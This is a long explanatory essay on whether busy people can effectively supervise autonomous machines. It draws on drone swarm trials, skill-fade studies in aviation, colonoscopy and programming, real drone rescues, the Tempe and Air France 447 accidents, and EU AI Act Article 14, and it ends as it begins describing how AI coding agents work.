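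The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan with several phases, which the commander could start one at a time. The commander could also order the swarm to inspect a building and let the software choose suitable vehicles. Two people who had helped develop the system took turns as commander.

The total of 100 included simulated vehicles. In the shift with the most visitors, the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The count reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated ones, which cannot block each other or crash. On the last day, the team put 140 real vehicles at the launch area, but two commanders shared the work.

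Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and an algorithm used these to estimate their workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 estimates, 377 (about 3%) exceeded the overload threshold. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams said that commanders crossed the threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed their missions.

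Launching a prepared plan took seconds, but finding out what had become of it was much harder. In the first 35 minutes of the visitors' shift, 16% of the workload estimates were above the overload threshold. The highest came when the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still stuck, and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been put out of action. The longest overload of that shift lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander worked out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

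The longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes 15 seconds, came the next day, when the communication network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with simulated vehicles. The commander had hardly any real robots to supervise, but was overloaded because the system itself needed attention. In SHERPA's simulation, too, demands on the human grew when the plan went wrong. A four-minute overload may be acceptable for a commander with colleagues nearby, but a drone drifting towards a rock face could crash well before the overload ended.

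Later in the same shift, the team launched real vehicles in strong wind, and drones of one older model began to fall from the sky almost at once. The commander was not receiving data from the vehicles and could not send them orders. The commander began ordering that model to return only about six minutes after the launch. Team members had already noticed the problem and were asking for the recall, so the failure was a delay in acting on it.

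The 3% figure is also less precise than it looks. No eye tracker would fit inside the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task, even though watching the display was a large part of the job. The noise meter kept failing, and stress probably raised the estimates of physical effort. The workload estimates rose and fell plausibly with events, but a slightly different threshold or visual estimate could have changed the share of overload.

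The commander was the only person giving orders to the swarm, but many others kept it running:

- Safety spotters watched the vehicles in the field.
- Other staff changed the drones' batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.
- A team member set up the software that passed orders to the vehicles.
- Someone walked among the landed drones with a device to revive those that the simulated enemy had put out of action.
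- The experimenter relayed radio messages that needed the commander's response.
- The team leader gave instructions and helped sort out problems.

One guide with a tablet could not replace this group in a real rescue. Some of the jobs existed only because of the military game or the experiment, but in a mountain rescue someone would still have to manage batteries, communications and safety. SHERPA gave part of this work to its rover, which was meant to recharge the small drones, but the rescuer would also have to deal with the rover if it got stuck.

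One commander described feeling "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose vehicles. In shifts that mixed real and simulated drones, the commander had to select each simulated drone by hand, because the software might launch a real one by mistake and endanger the spotters. With dependable automatic selection, the commander could send out a whole group with one order. The number of robots a person can supervise therefore depends heavily on how many decisions they can safely leave to the software.

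### Supervisors with no rescue of their own

None of the supervisors in these trials had to carry out a rescue at the same time. SHERPA's test users only operated drones, even though the project's premise was that rescuers would be too busy to supervise them. Robinson and colleagues' operators sat in a command room, and their extra task of checking detections was part of running the robots. Adams and colleagues' commanders wore headsets that blocked their view of the room, so the headsets could not be used while crossing a steep slope.

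These trials show what trained people can achieve when they give the robots their full attention, usually with other staff to keep the robots safe, so they do not show that a busy supervisor can oversee autonomous robots. The difficulties are more likely to carry over to a real rescue than the successes. If experts at their screens let a detected survivor wait ten minutes, or needed several minutes to find out what their drones were doing, a rescuer with a casualty would probably take longer. The extra people found through mixed initiative in SHERPA's simulation might not be found if the rescuer could not spare five minutes in ten for the joypad.

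This leaves open whether a rescue service needs a second person to run the drones. With the worst search plan, the simulated drones found 2.6 people when working alone and 7.8 with a full-time human partner. A busy rescuer's result could lie anywhere between those figures, or below 2.6 if the rescuer pulled a drone off its route and was then too busy to put it back. One rescuer might be enough if the result were close to 7.8, but if it were close to 2.6, the service would need a second person or would have to accept that the drones would search only where the plan sent them.

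A trial could narrow this range by giving mountain guides a casualty to treat or a difficult route to cover while drones searched nearby. One drone would develop a hidden fault, such as a dead camera, and another would need help with a poor search plan. The researchers could compare the busy guides with teams with a dedicated drone operator and with drones that nobody could help. The system's developers should not take the guides' place, because they know its weaknesses too well. In TRADR (2018), another European rescue-robot project, firefighters operated the system in three demonstrations at an industrial site in Italy, so rescue services can provide people for such work.

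The researchers would also have to measure how well the guide treated the casualty. If they counted only the faults noticed and the people found, a guide who abandoned the casualty to watch the tablet would look like the best supervisor.

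## Studies of whether skills fade when a machine does the work

A trial lasting a few hours can't show how several years of working with drones would affect a rescuer's skills. Three skills might change. The first is doing the machine's task by hand, such as flying the drone or searching a gully on foot. The second is judging the situation, such as working out which parts of a valley are still unsearched. The third is noticing that the machine is wrong, as when the map shows a gully as searched although the camera wasn't working. These skills may fade at different speeds, and most studies measure only one or two of them.

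### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested all three skills in a Boeing 747 simulator. The 16 airline pilots had flown for almost 18,000 hours on average, 73% of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a programmed route. A copilot did whatever the pilots asked but followed the researchers' instructions never to point out a problem.

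The pilots still flew well by hand, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off. When the pilots flew an arrival that way, they left the assigned course on one of 48 occasions and missed the assigned altitude on five. With the autopilot, they never left the course and missed the altitude once, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, straying from 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

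The pilots did worse at judging the situation. Without the flight computer, they had to work out where they were and what came next, which none of them ever practised. Nearly all could still operate the older radio navigation equipment. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot avoided all of these errors.

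To test whether pilots would notice a fault, the researchers secretly disabled the warning system and made three instruments give false readings:

| Faulty instrument | Noticed a problem | Diagnosed it | Left the assigned altitude or heading, or nearly stalled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 9 | 6 |
| Airspeed indicator | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 |

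The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 faults and diagnosed 37, but in 33 cases the aircraft still went off its altitude or heading or came close to a stall. For people who sat facing the instruments and had no other job, noticing a fault was easier than understanding it or acting in time. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses did no better than the rest, perhaps because the courses covered only a few familiar failures.

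Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier, so they had to infer that the weaker skills had declined. The inference is reasonable because all 16 pilots said they had once trained thoroughly in both hand-flying and radio navigation. It also fits a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had mostly survived, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated. Well-trained pilots seem to lose these thinking skills before the manual skill that Bainbridge expected to fade.

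About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills as long as they follow what the computer is doing instead of letting their minds drift. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Wandering thoughts could also have caused errors during the test without any loss of skill. But if the explanation is right, a busy supervisor would get little of the practice that preserves skills, because their mind has to be elsewhere.

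### Doctors who had help finding polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

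The 19 doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before they started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of unaided examinations (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. These figures measure how well the doctors found growths without the AI. They don't show whether the doctors would have noticed a growth that the AI missed while it was on.

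Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

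The patients may have changed too. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result, but the researchers could not adjust for any differences that nobody had recorded.

The examinations done with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these patients, also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. If the doctors had only lost unaided skill, working AI should have brought the rate back to about 28.4% or higher. A heavier schedule, or patients with fewer growths, would have lowered the rate both with and without AI. However, the drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could be chance, or the AI may not have made up for doctors who had stopped looking as hard.

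Before-and-after studies can't rule out the effects of other things that changed when the machine arrived. Luck can also distort their results. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which would happen if some of the earlier success had been luck. Similarly, the rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. A comparison group of clinics that never received the AI would have gone through the same suspension of screening, and would have shown how much of the fall to expect without AI.

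Even a real fall might not be a loss of skill. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest "skill reallocation", in which doctors spend less effort on scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmless as long as somebody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. Replying to this letter and other criticism, the Polish researchers said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the question.

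A Norwegian trial then found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI was introduced, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rates before and after AI were almost the same.

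The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error for the experienced Norwegian doctors allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Polish doctors were also measured while they were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians were measured after they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone.

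A rescue service that flew drones on only some searches would resemble the Polish case. If its rescuers searched less carefully on foot because they had got used to the drone searching for them, a reminder at the start of the day might be enough, but if they had forgotten how to search, they would need to practise.

### Programmers learning with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) avoided the weaknesses of a before-and-after study by randomly assigning 52 programmers to two groups. None had used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. Half could use a chat assistant that would write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

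The group with AI scored about 50% on the quiz and the group without it about 65%, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27. (Anthropic's summary of the study gives 67% for the second group, which doesn't match that gap.) The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

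The quiz tested judgment, through questions about concepts and what a piece of code does, but not writing code by hand. Its debugging questions tested something close to noticing that the machine is wrong. However, unlike a supervisor reading an agent's work, someone answering a debugging question knows there is a bug to find.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Of the 24 AI users the researchers sorted by behaviour, 12 relied on the assistant to write or repair their code and averaged about 33%. The other 12 asked for explanations or asked about concepts, and averaged about 69%, no worse than people without AI. Four people who only pasted in the assistant's code scored 39%, while two who did much the same but then asked questions about the code scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked questions may have been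 keener learners to begin with.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 experiment with logic puzzles, similarly found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. It has a similar weakness, because the people who asked for help may also have been the ones who found the puzzles hard.

Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of learning with AI agents, because users don't even have to think of a question, but they didn't test this. They also gave the quiz minutes after the task, so nobody knows how the groups would have compared a month later. Employers who want staff to practise unaided may find that telling them to is not enough, since 35% of the people told not to use AI in the study's first trial run used it anyway.

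### Losing a skill and never learning it

Some participants in the programming experiment finished the work without learning Trio, which none of them had known beforehand. For a rescue service, never learning a skill may be a bigger danger in the long run than losing one. A guide who searched valleys for fifteen years before the drones came may get rusty, but can still compare the drone's search with what a person would have done. A volunteer who joins later might never develop that judgment, and a refresher course is little use to someone who never learned the skill.

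The reassuring results come from people who first learned to do the work without automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings on hand-flying may no longer hold if airlines reduce basic training in it. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and then completed its first phase without AI. Their results don't show what happens to a doctor who has AI from the first day.

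A before-and-after study can't detect skills that newcomers never acquire, because they have no earlier skill level to compare against. Routine records don't help much either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data companies collect on AI use reveal how people apply existing skills far more readily than how they form new ones.

The change could also be slow enough to miss. Suppose that a rescue service replaces 5% of its volunteers each year, and that on a test of searching without drones, veterans score 80 and newcomers who trained with drones score 60. The average would fall by only one point in the first year, which could be mistaken for chance variation. After ten years, about 40% of the volunteers would be newcomers, the average would be 72, and many of the veterans who could have taught the newcomers to search without drones would have left.

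Good results with drones wouldn't reveal whether a rescue team's own skills had faded. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI yet differ in the skill they have acquired. Two rescue teams could likewise find the same number of walkers with drones, and only a test without drones would show which team could manage if a storm grounded them.

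### Emergency skills between emergencies

None of these studies followed rescuers who work with autonomous drones. The evidence is better on how fast people forget emergency skills they rarely use, but people in those studies forgot because they lacked practice, and no machine had taken over the task.

*Three-Month Retention of Basic Life Support with an Automated External Defibrillator* reports test results for members of the public after a resuscitation course and three months later. The share who passed fell from 57% or 59%, depending on the teaching method, to 11%. Passing required getting all 17 steps right, so the pass rate exaggerates how much skill people lost. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a fall from 97% to 88% in the chance of getting each one right would produce the same drop. Even that smaller decline is serious if the forgotten step is opening the airway.

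*First aid skill retention of first responders within the workplace* found that many skills had deteriorated to a possibly unacceptable level as early as 30 days after training, although the certificates were valid for two years. A systematic review, *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, found that resuscitation skills decline between 4 and 12 months after training, and skills in other high-risk procedures between 6 and 18 months. The decline is steepest at first. But in *The efficacy of BLS training among fifth-year medical students*, total scores stayed about the same over three retests, though the students pressed too deeply on the chest at the first retest and did so even more at the last.

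These studies don't establish the best interval between refreshers, because a test after three months can show that a skill has faded, but not when. They do suggest that two years is too long to go without a first aid refresher. Going by the review, a service would want to refresh resuscitation within about four months and other high-risk procedures within about six. The workplace study would justify a first refresher after a month.

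For avalanche transceivers, the radio devices that let companions find someone under the snow, the evidence is about learning rather than forgetting. *Avalanche transceiver search times during avalanche companion rescue* found that a single practice search made people more than a minute faster on the next one, and survival drops sharply after 15 to 20 minutes. The device's automated spoken directions helped more on the second search, when people had already practised, than on the first. Geismar (2014), in *What Do Avalanche Students Recall One Year Post Course?*, surveyed students about what they remembered from their training, which doesn't show whether they could still find a buried person. Neither study shows how often people need refresher training.

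The closest evidence for drone piloting comes from aircraft. According to Casner and colleagues, the rules allow a pilot to go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but only six months for flying on instruments, which demands more thought. Steering a drone away from a rock the rescuer can see is more like flying by sight, while working out where a drone has gone and whether its battery will last is more like flying on instruments. If the comparison holds, rescuers would need to practise working out such problems at least twice a year but could practise steering less often. Real searches wouldn't provide that practice if, as in the earlier illustration, each volunteer handled a fault about once every twenty years.

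### Whether expertise makes a better supervisor

Preserving skills helps oversight only if skilled people supervise better. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* tested this with 27 people, who watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Each tunnel contained a point where the robot got stuck or took a poor route. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by marking a place for the robot to go. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered.

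Eleven participants were novices, 11 had some knowledge of AI and robotics, and five were experienced with the simulator or the field. The novices intervened earliest, often as soon as the robot seemed to hesitate, while the other two groups gave it more time to recover on its own. The robot covered more ground after those two groups intervened than it did alone. When novices intervened, it did not do significantly better than it did alone, and in some cases it did worse. Novices often pointed it in an unhelpful direction, such as into a narrow tunnel.

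Yet among the 19 people who rated their confidence out of ten, novices averaged 7.0, experienced users 6.8 and the middle group only 4.2. A rescue service therefore couldn't rely on volunteers to know when they needed more training.

In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It kept moving almost to the end of the mission, then chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this mistake. A robot searching the wrong place is harder to notice than one jammed against a wall, because it looks much like a robot searching the right place.

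The benefit of expertise is less certain than the reported statistics suggest. There were only five experts, and the analysis appears to treat the 108 missions as if each had been done by a different person, which makes differences between the groups look more reliable than they are. The experts may also have differed from the novices in ways other than experience, since years of simulator experience cannot be randomly assigned.

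Expertise here meant knowledge of robots, not of tunnels or rescue. By that standard, a mountain guide with thirty years of experience but none with robots is a novice. The guide may be the best person to decide which gully to search, but may still interrupt a drone that was about to free itself. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask when it needed help. The guide would then have to judge when to step in only for problems that the robot can't detect.

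## Real searches, accidents and who was held responsible

Rescue services already fly drones with software that looks for people. In two recent searches where the software helped to find someone, trained pilots supervised it, so the rescuers on the slope did not have to.

### Monviso and Kosciuszko

In September 2024 Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old doctor, disappeared on Monviso, a 3,841-metre peak in the western Alps. Clues from his phone pointed to the north face, which has 183 hectares of steep ground and hanging glaciers, according to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*. The following July, Italy's alpine rescue corps, the volunteer service that SHERPA's engineers had in mind, used drones to take 2,600 pictures of the face in five hours, over ground too dangerous for people to search.

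The Indian broadcaster NDTV names the pilots as Saverio Isola and Giorgio Viana. After the flights, the team fed the pictures into software that marked "suspicious spots", one of which was Ivaldo's helmet. People then checked every spot, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. None of these accounts reports how many spots turned out to be rock or rubbish.

Without the software, a person spending 30 seconds on each picture would have needed almost 22 hours to look through them all. But Ivaldo had been missing for ten months, so the team could fly first and study the results later, which is rarely possible when the missing person may still be alive.

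The second search was more urgent. On the evening of 23 June 2026, two hikers failed to return from a walking track in Australia's Kosciuszko National Park. Police and emergency service volunteers set out on foot in the cold, and the state fire service sent a drone operator to the command post to search the area in a grid. According to Fire and Rescue NSW (2026), the drone's software detected the pair in the bush, and its thermal camera zoomed in to confirm the find. The operator then switched on a spotlight to guide the ground crew. Kobalenko's *In First-of-Its-Kind Rescue, AI Drone Finds Lost Hikers in Australian Park* identifies the pilot as Russell Turner and adds that police and volunteers spoke to the hikers through the drone's loudspeaker.

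The hikers were about 500 metres off the track, and DroneXL reports that ground teams took about four hours to reach them. The alarm came at about 7pm and the men were safe by around midnight, so although the drone shortened the search, rescuers spent most of the operation walking to them in the dark.

Phillip Eberle, the inspector who oversaw the search, said the software might give an object "a 35 per cent chance of being human". The pilot then flies over to check. The fire service deliberately sets the threshold low, because the software would miss people if it flagged only certain matches. If the 35% is accurate, about two in three objects with that score are not people. The fire service has not published the number of false alarms, and DroneXL called for agencies to release such figures.

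A pilot at a command post has time to check many false alarms. If a search produces 30 and each takes a minute to check, the pilot loses half an hour, but a rescuer who is free for one minute in every 20 would need ten hours.

SHERPA's designers put most of their effort into software that planned and flew the route. In their 2016 simulation, the user still had to spot missing people in the video. On Monviso and in Kosciuszko, by contrast, software did the first round of looking, while a person with no other job took charge of the flight and the checking. The busy rescuers only had to walk towards a light. This arrangement needs an extra person, which SHERPA was meant to avoid. At Kosciuszko, though, that person was a local firefighter trained by the fire service's aviation unit and did not have to come from the ground team.

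Neither case shows how much the software added. The Australian hikers were awake and waving the red light of a phone, so an attentive pilot might have seen them without the software. Someone lying unconscious under a tree would be a harder test. This rescue was also the first time the fire service's software had found anyone in a real operation, and the published accounts do not include the number of earlier searches in which it was used. Agencies have much more reason to announce a rescue than a drone search that found nobody.

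### Tempe, March 2018

Accident investigators record failures in far more detail. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving while a safety operator sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road, keep her hands and foot close to the controls, and take over in an emergency.

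The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and from a camera that faced the operator. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---:|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
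| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software calculates that a collision is imminent and holds back from braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
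| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. It came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

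Of the four parts of oversight, noticing failed. A person in the road needs little interpretation, and the right decision was to brake, but the operator looked up too late to act. A rescuer who is free to watch the machine for one minute in 20 looks away 95% of the time, nearly three times as much as the operator did. However, most drone faults leave more than four seconds to respond.

The investigators also found serious failings at Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It had cameras that could have revealed phone use, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar might interfere with the radar in Uber's own system. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking active. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions and slowed to under 10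 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

The one-second pause before braking was also deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they added the pause to give the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the pause began, even though the engineers were relying on her as the main safeguard in an emergency.

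The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. This fits the laboratory findings only in part, because researchers assigned their participants other tasks, whereas the operator chose to watch a show. But she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and that experience may have persuaded her that watching was safe.

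When Uber resumed testing, it put two operators in each car again and installed a camera system that alerts the driver and a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. The same system would be useless for a busy rescuer, who would look away from the agent so often that the alert would sound almost constantly.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board when its airspeed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes earlier. The two co-pilots at the controls noticed the problem at once. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

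One co-pilot took over by hand and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he mostly kept it up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic about four minutes and 20 seconds after the co-pilot took over, and everyone on board died.

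Valid speed readings had returned within about a minute, so for most of the fall the pilots had a flyable aircraft but did not know what it was doing. The stall warning made this harder to work out, because it stopped when the measured speed was so low that the computer treated the readings as invalid. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

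In this case, the pilots first misunderstood the situation and then made wrong decisions as a result. The BEA found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable speed readings there. In Casner and colleagues' simulator, too, pilots who noticed a false speed reading usually still got into trouble.

A louder alarm would have helped the Tempe operator if it had come early enough, but it would not have helped these pilots, who already had several alarms. A rescuer whose tablet shows a drone sinking with its motors at full power and its position uncertain could be in the same situation as the pilots, but with less training and while also holding a rope.

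### One trip among 50,000

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the crash. The investigators examined one trip almost second by second, so their account of how the oversight failed is convincing, but it can't show how often operators failed to watch the road.

If operators were looking at a phone on one trip in ten, about 5,000 trips would have had a distracted operator, and one of them ended in a death. If it was one trip in a thousand, there would have been only about 50 such trips, and distraction would look a hundred times more dangerous per trip. The details of the crash are compatible with both rates. Uber's camera recordings might have shown how often operators were distracted, but hardly anyone looked at them.

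The company's other records don't fill the gap, because they leave out takeovers that prevented a crash. In the roughly 18 months before the fatal crash, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

The same applies to Air France 447. Other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely.

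### Who took the blame

The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law keeps its accident reports out of civil claims for damages. But prosecutors had to decide whom to charge for the Tempe crash. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation.

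Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls the position of such people a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, despite having only limited control over what the system did, and that this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Air France 447 is one of her main examples, because attention to the pilots' mistakes obscured how automation had shaped their situation.

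The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea. The operator had a brake pedal, a clear view and a few seconds to use them, and she was breaking a company rule against using phones. The term would suit her better if she had been watching the road and still hit the woman because the car gave her no warning. The uneven outcome does fit, because the NTSB found failings at every level of the company, from the braking software to the unwatched recordings, yet the only person convicted of a crime was the most junior one involved.

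A busy rescuer would be a clearer case. Suppose a missing walker dies in a gully that the software had marked as searched even though the thermal camera had failed. The family's lawyer would probably start with the rescuer who ordered the scan and was the last person to give the drone an instruction. Yet the rescuer was climbing, as their job required, rather than watching a show, and the designers had assumed from the start that the rescuer would be too busy to look.

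Some philosophers conclude nearly the opposite, that a system with nobody answerable for it is worse. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that it should be possible to trace what a machine does back to at least one person who understands its capabilities and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Without such a person, a rescue service could tell the family only that the software had made an error. A person who expects to answer for a search also has a reason to ask awkward questions beforehand, such as how the software checks that a camera is working.

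The two positions conflict only if the answerable person has to be the one nearest to the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that person to be someone involved in the design. In a rescue service, this could be the officer who decides whether drones may fly without a dedicated pilot. Unlike a rescuer halfway up a gully, that officer can refuse permission, ask for more staff or keep the drones on the ground. The weakness of this answer is that senior people are good at passing responsibility down, and after an accident the person who touched the controls is much easier to identify than the person who approved the staffing.

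### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European lawmakers have tried to make sure that overseers have the means to do their job. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect faults and unexpected behaviour
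- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or something similar

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

*Regulating AI Agents* explains that the EU postponed these high-risk rules in June 2026. They will now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

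The Act's high-risk list includes software that sorts emergency calls, sends out police, firefighters or medical teams, or sets the order in which people get them. The Act leaves aircraft, including many drones, to aviation law, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly, but the EU has to take its requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules. Software that searches a drone's pictures for people is not listed as such. If it also ranked the places where rescue teams should go first, a regulator could argue that it was setting priorities for an emergency service. It would be safer for a rescue service to assume that the rules apply.

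A busy rescuer could meet some of these conditions. Training can cover the drone's limits and the danger of trusting it too much. A stop button that makes the drone hover or fly home takes a second to press if it is on a strap rather than packed in a rucksack. The rescuer also has the authority to ignore the drone and search a gully on foot.

A busy rescuer is likely to fail the monitoring requirement, because occasional glances miss most fast faults. Interpreting the output is also difficult for someone who didn't see what led up to it. Article 14 does not mention time, so a maker could provide every required display and button for a person who has no time to use them. A rescue service that left its overseers without that time might fail its duty to support them, but the law does not specify whether support includes a lighter workload.

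*Regulating AI Agents* concludes that the Act's oversight rules are a poor fit for systems meant to work largely independently of humans, as SHERPA's robots were. The simplest way for a rescue service to comply would be to name a drone pilot at the command post as the overseer, as the Australian fire service in effect did, and to drop the idea that the climbers can supervise.

That solution is harder to copy in call dispatch, the one emergency setting that the Act clearly covers. A dispatcher may be talking a caller through resuscitation while software ranks the waiting calls. If the software ranks a heart attack below a sprained ankle, the person most likely to be named as its overseer is the dispatcher, who is already busy with a call.

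## How people supervise AI software agents in practice

Many programmers, like the dispatcher, are already responsible for an AI agent's work while busy with their own. The companies that make these agents have records of millions of working sessions, far more than any rescue service has of its drone flights. The records include what users approved and when they interrupted, but not what they overlooked. An experiment and a set of interviews provide some evidence of what users overlook.

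### From request to result

An AI agent works in a loop. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a fault in a booking website. The AI model reads the request and chooses an action, such as searching the code for the booking page. Other software carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads before choosing the next action. The loop runs until the model presents a result, asks a question or needs permission, or the programmer interrupts.

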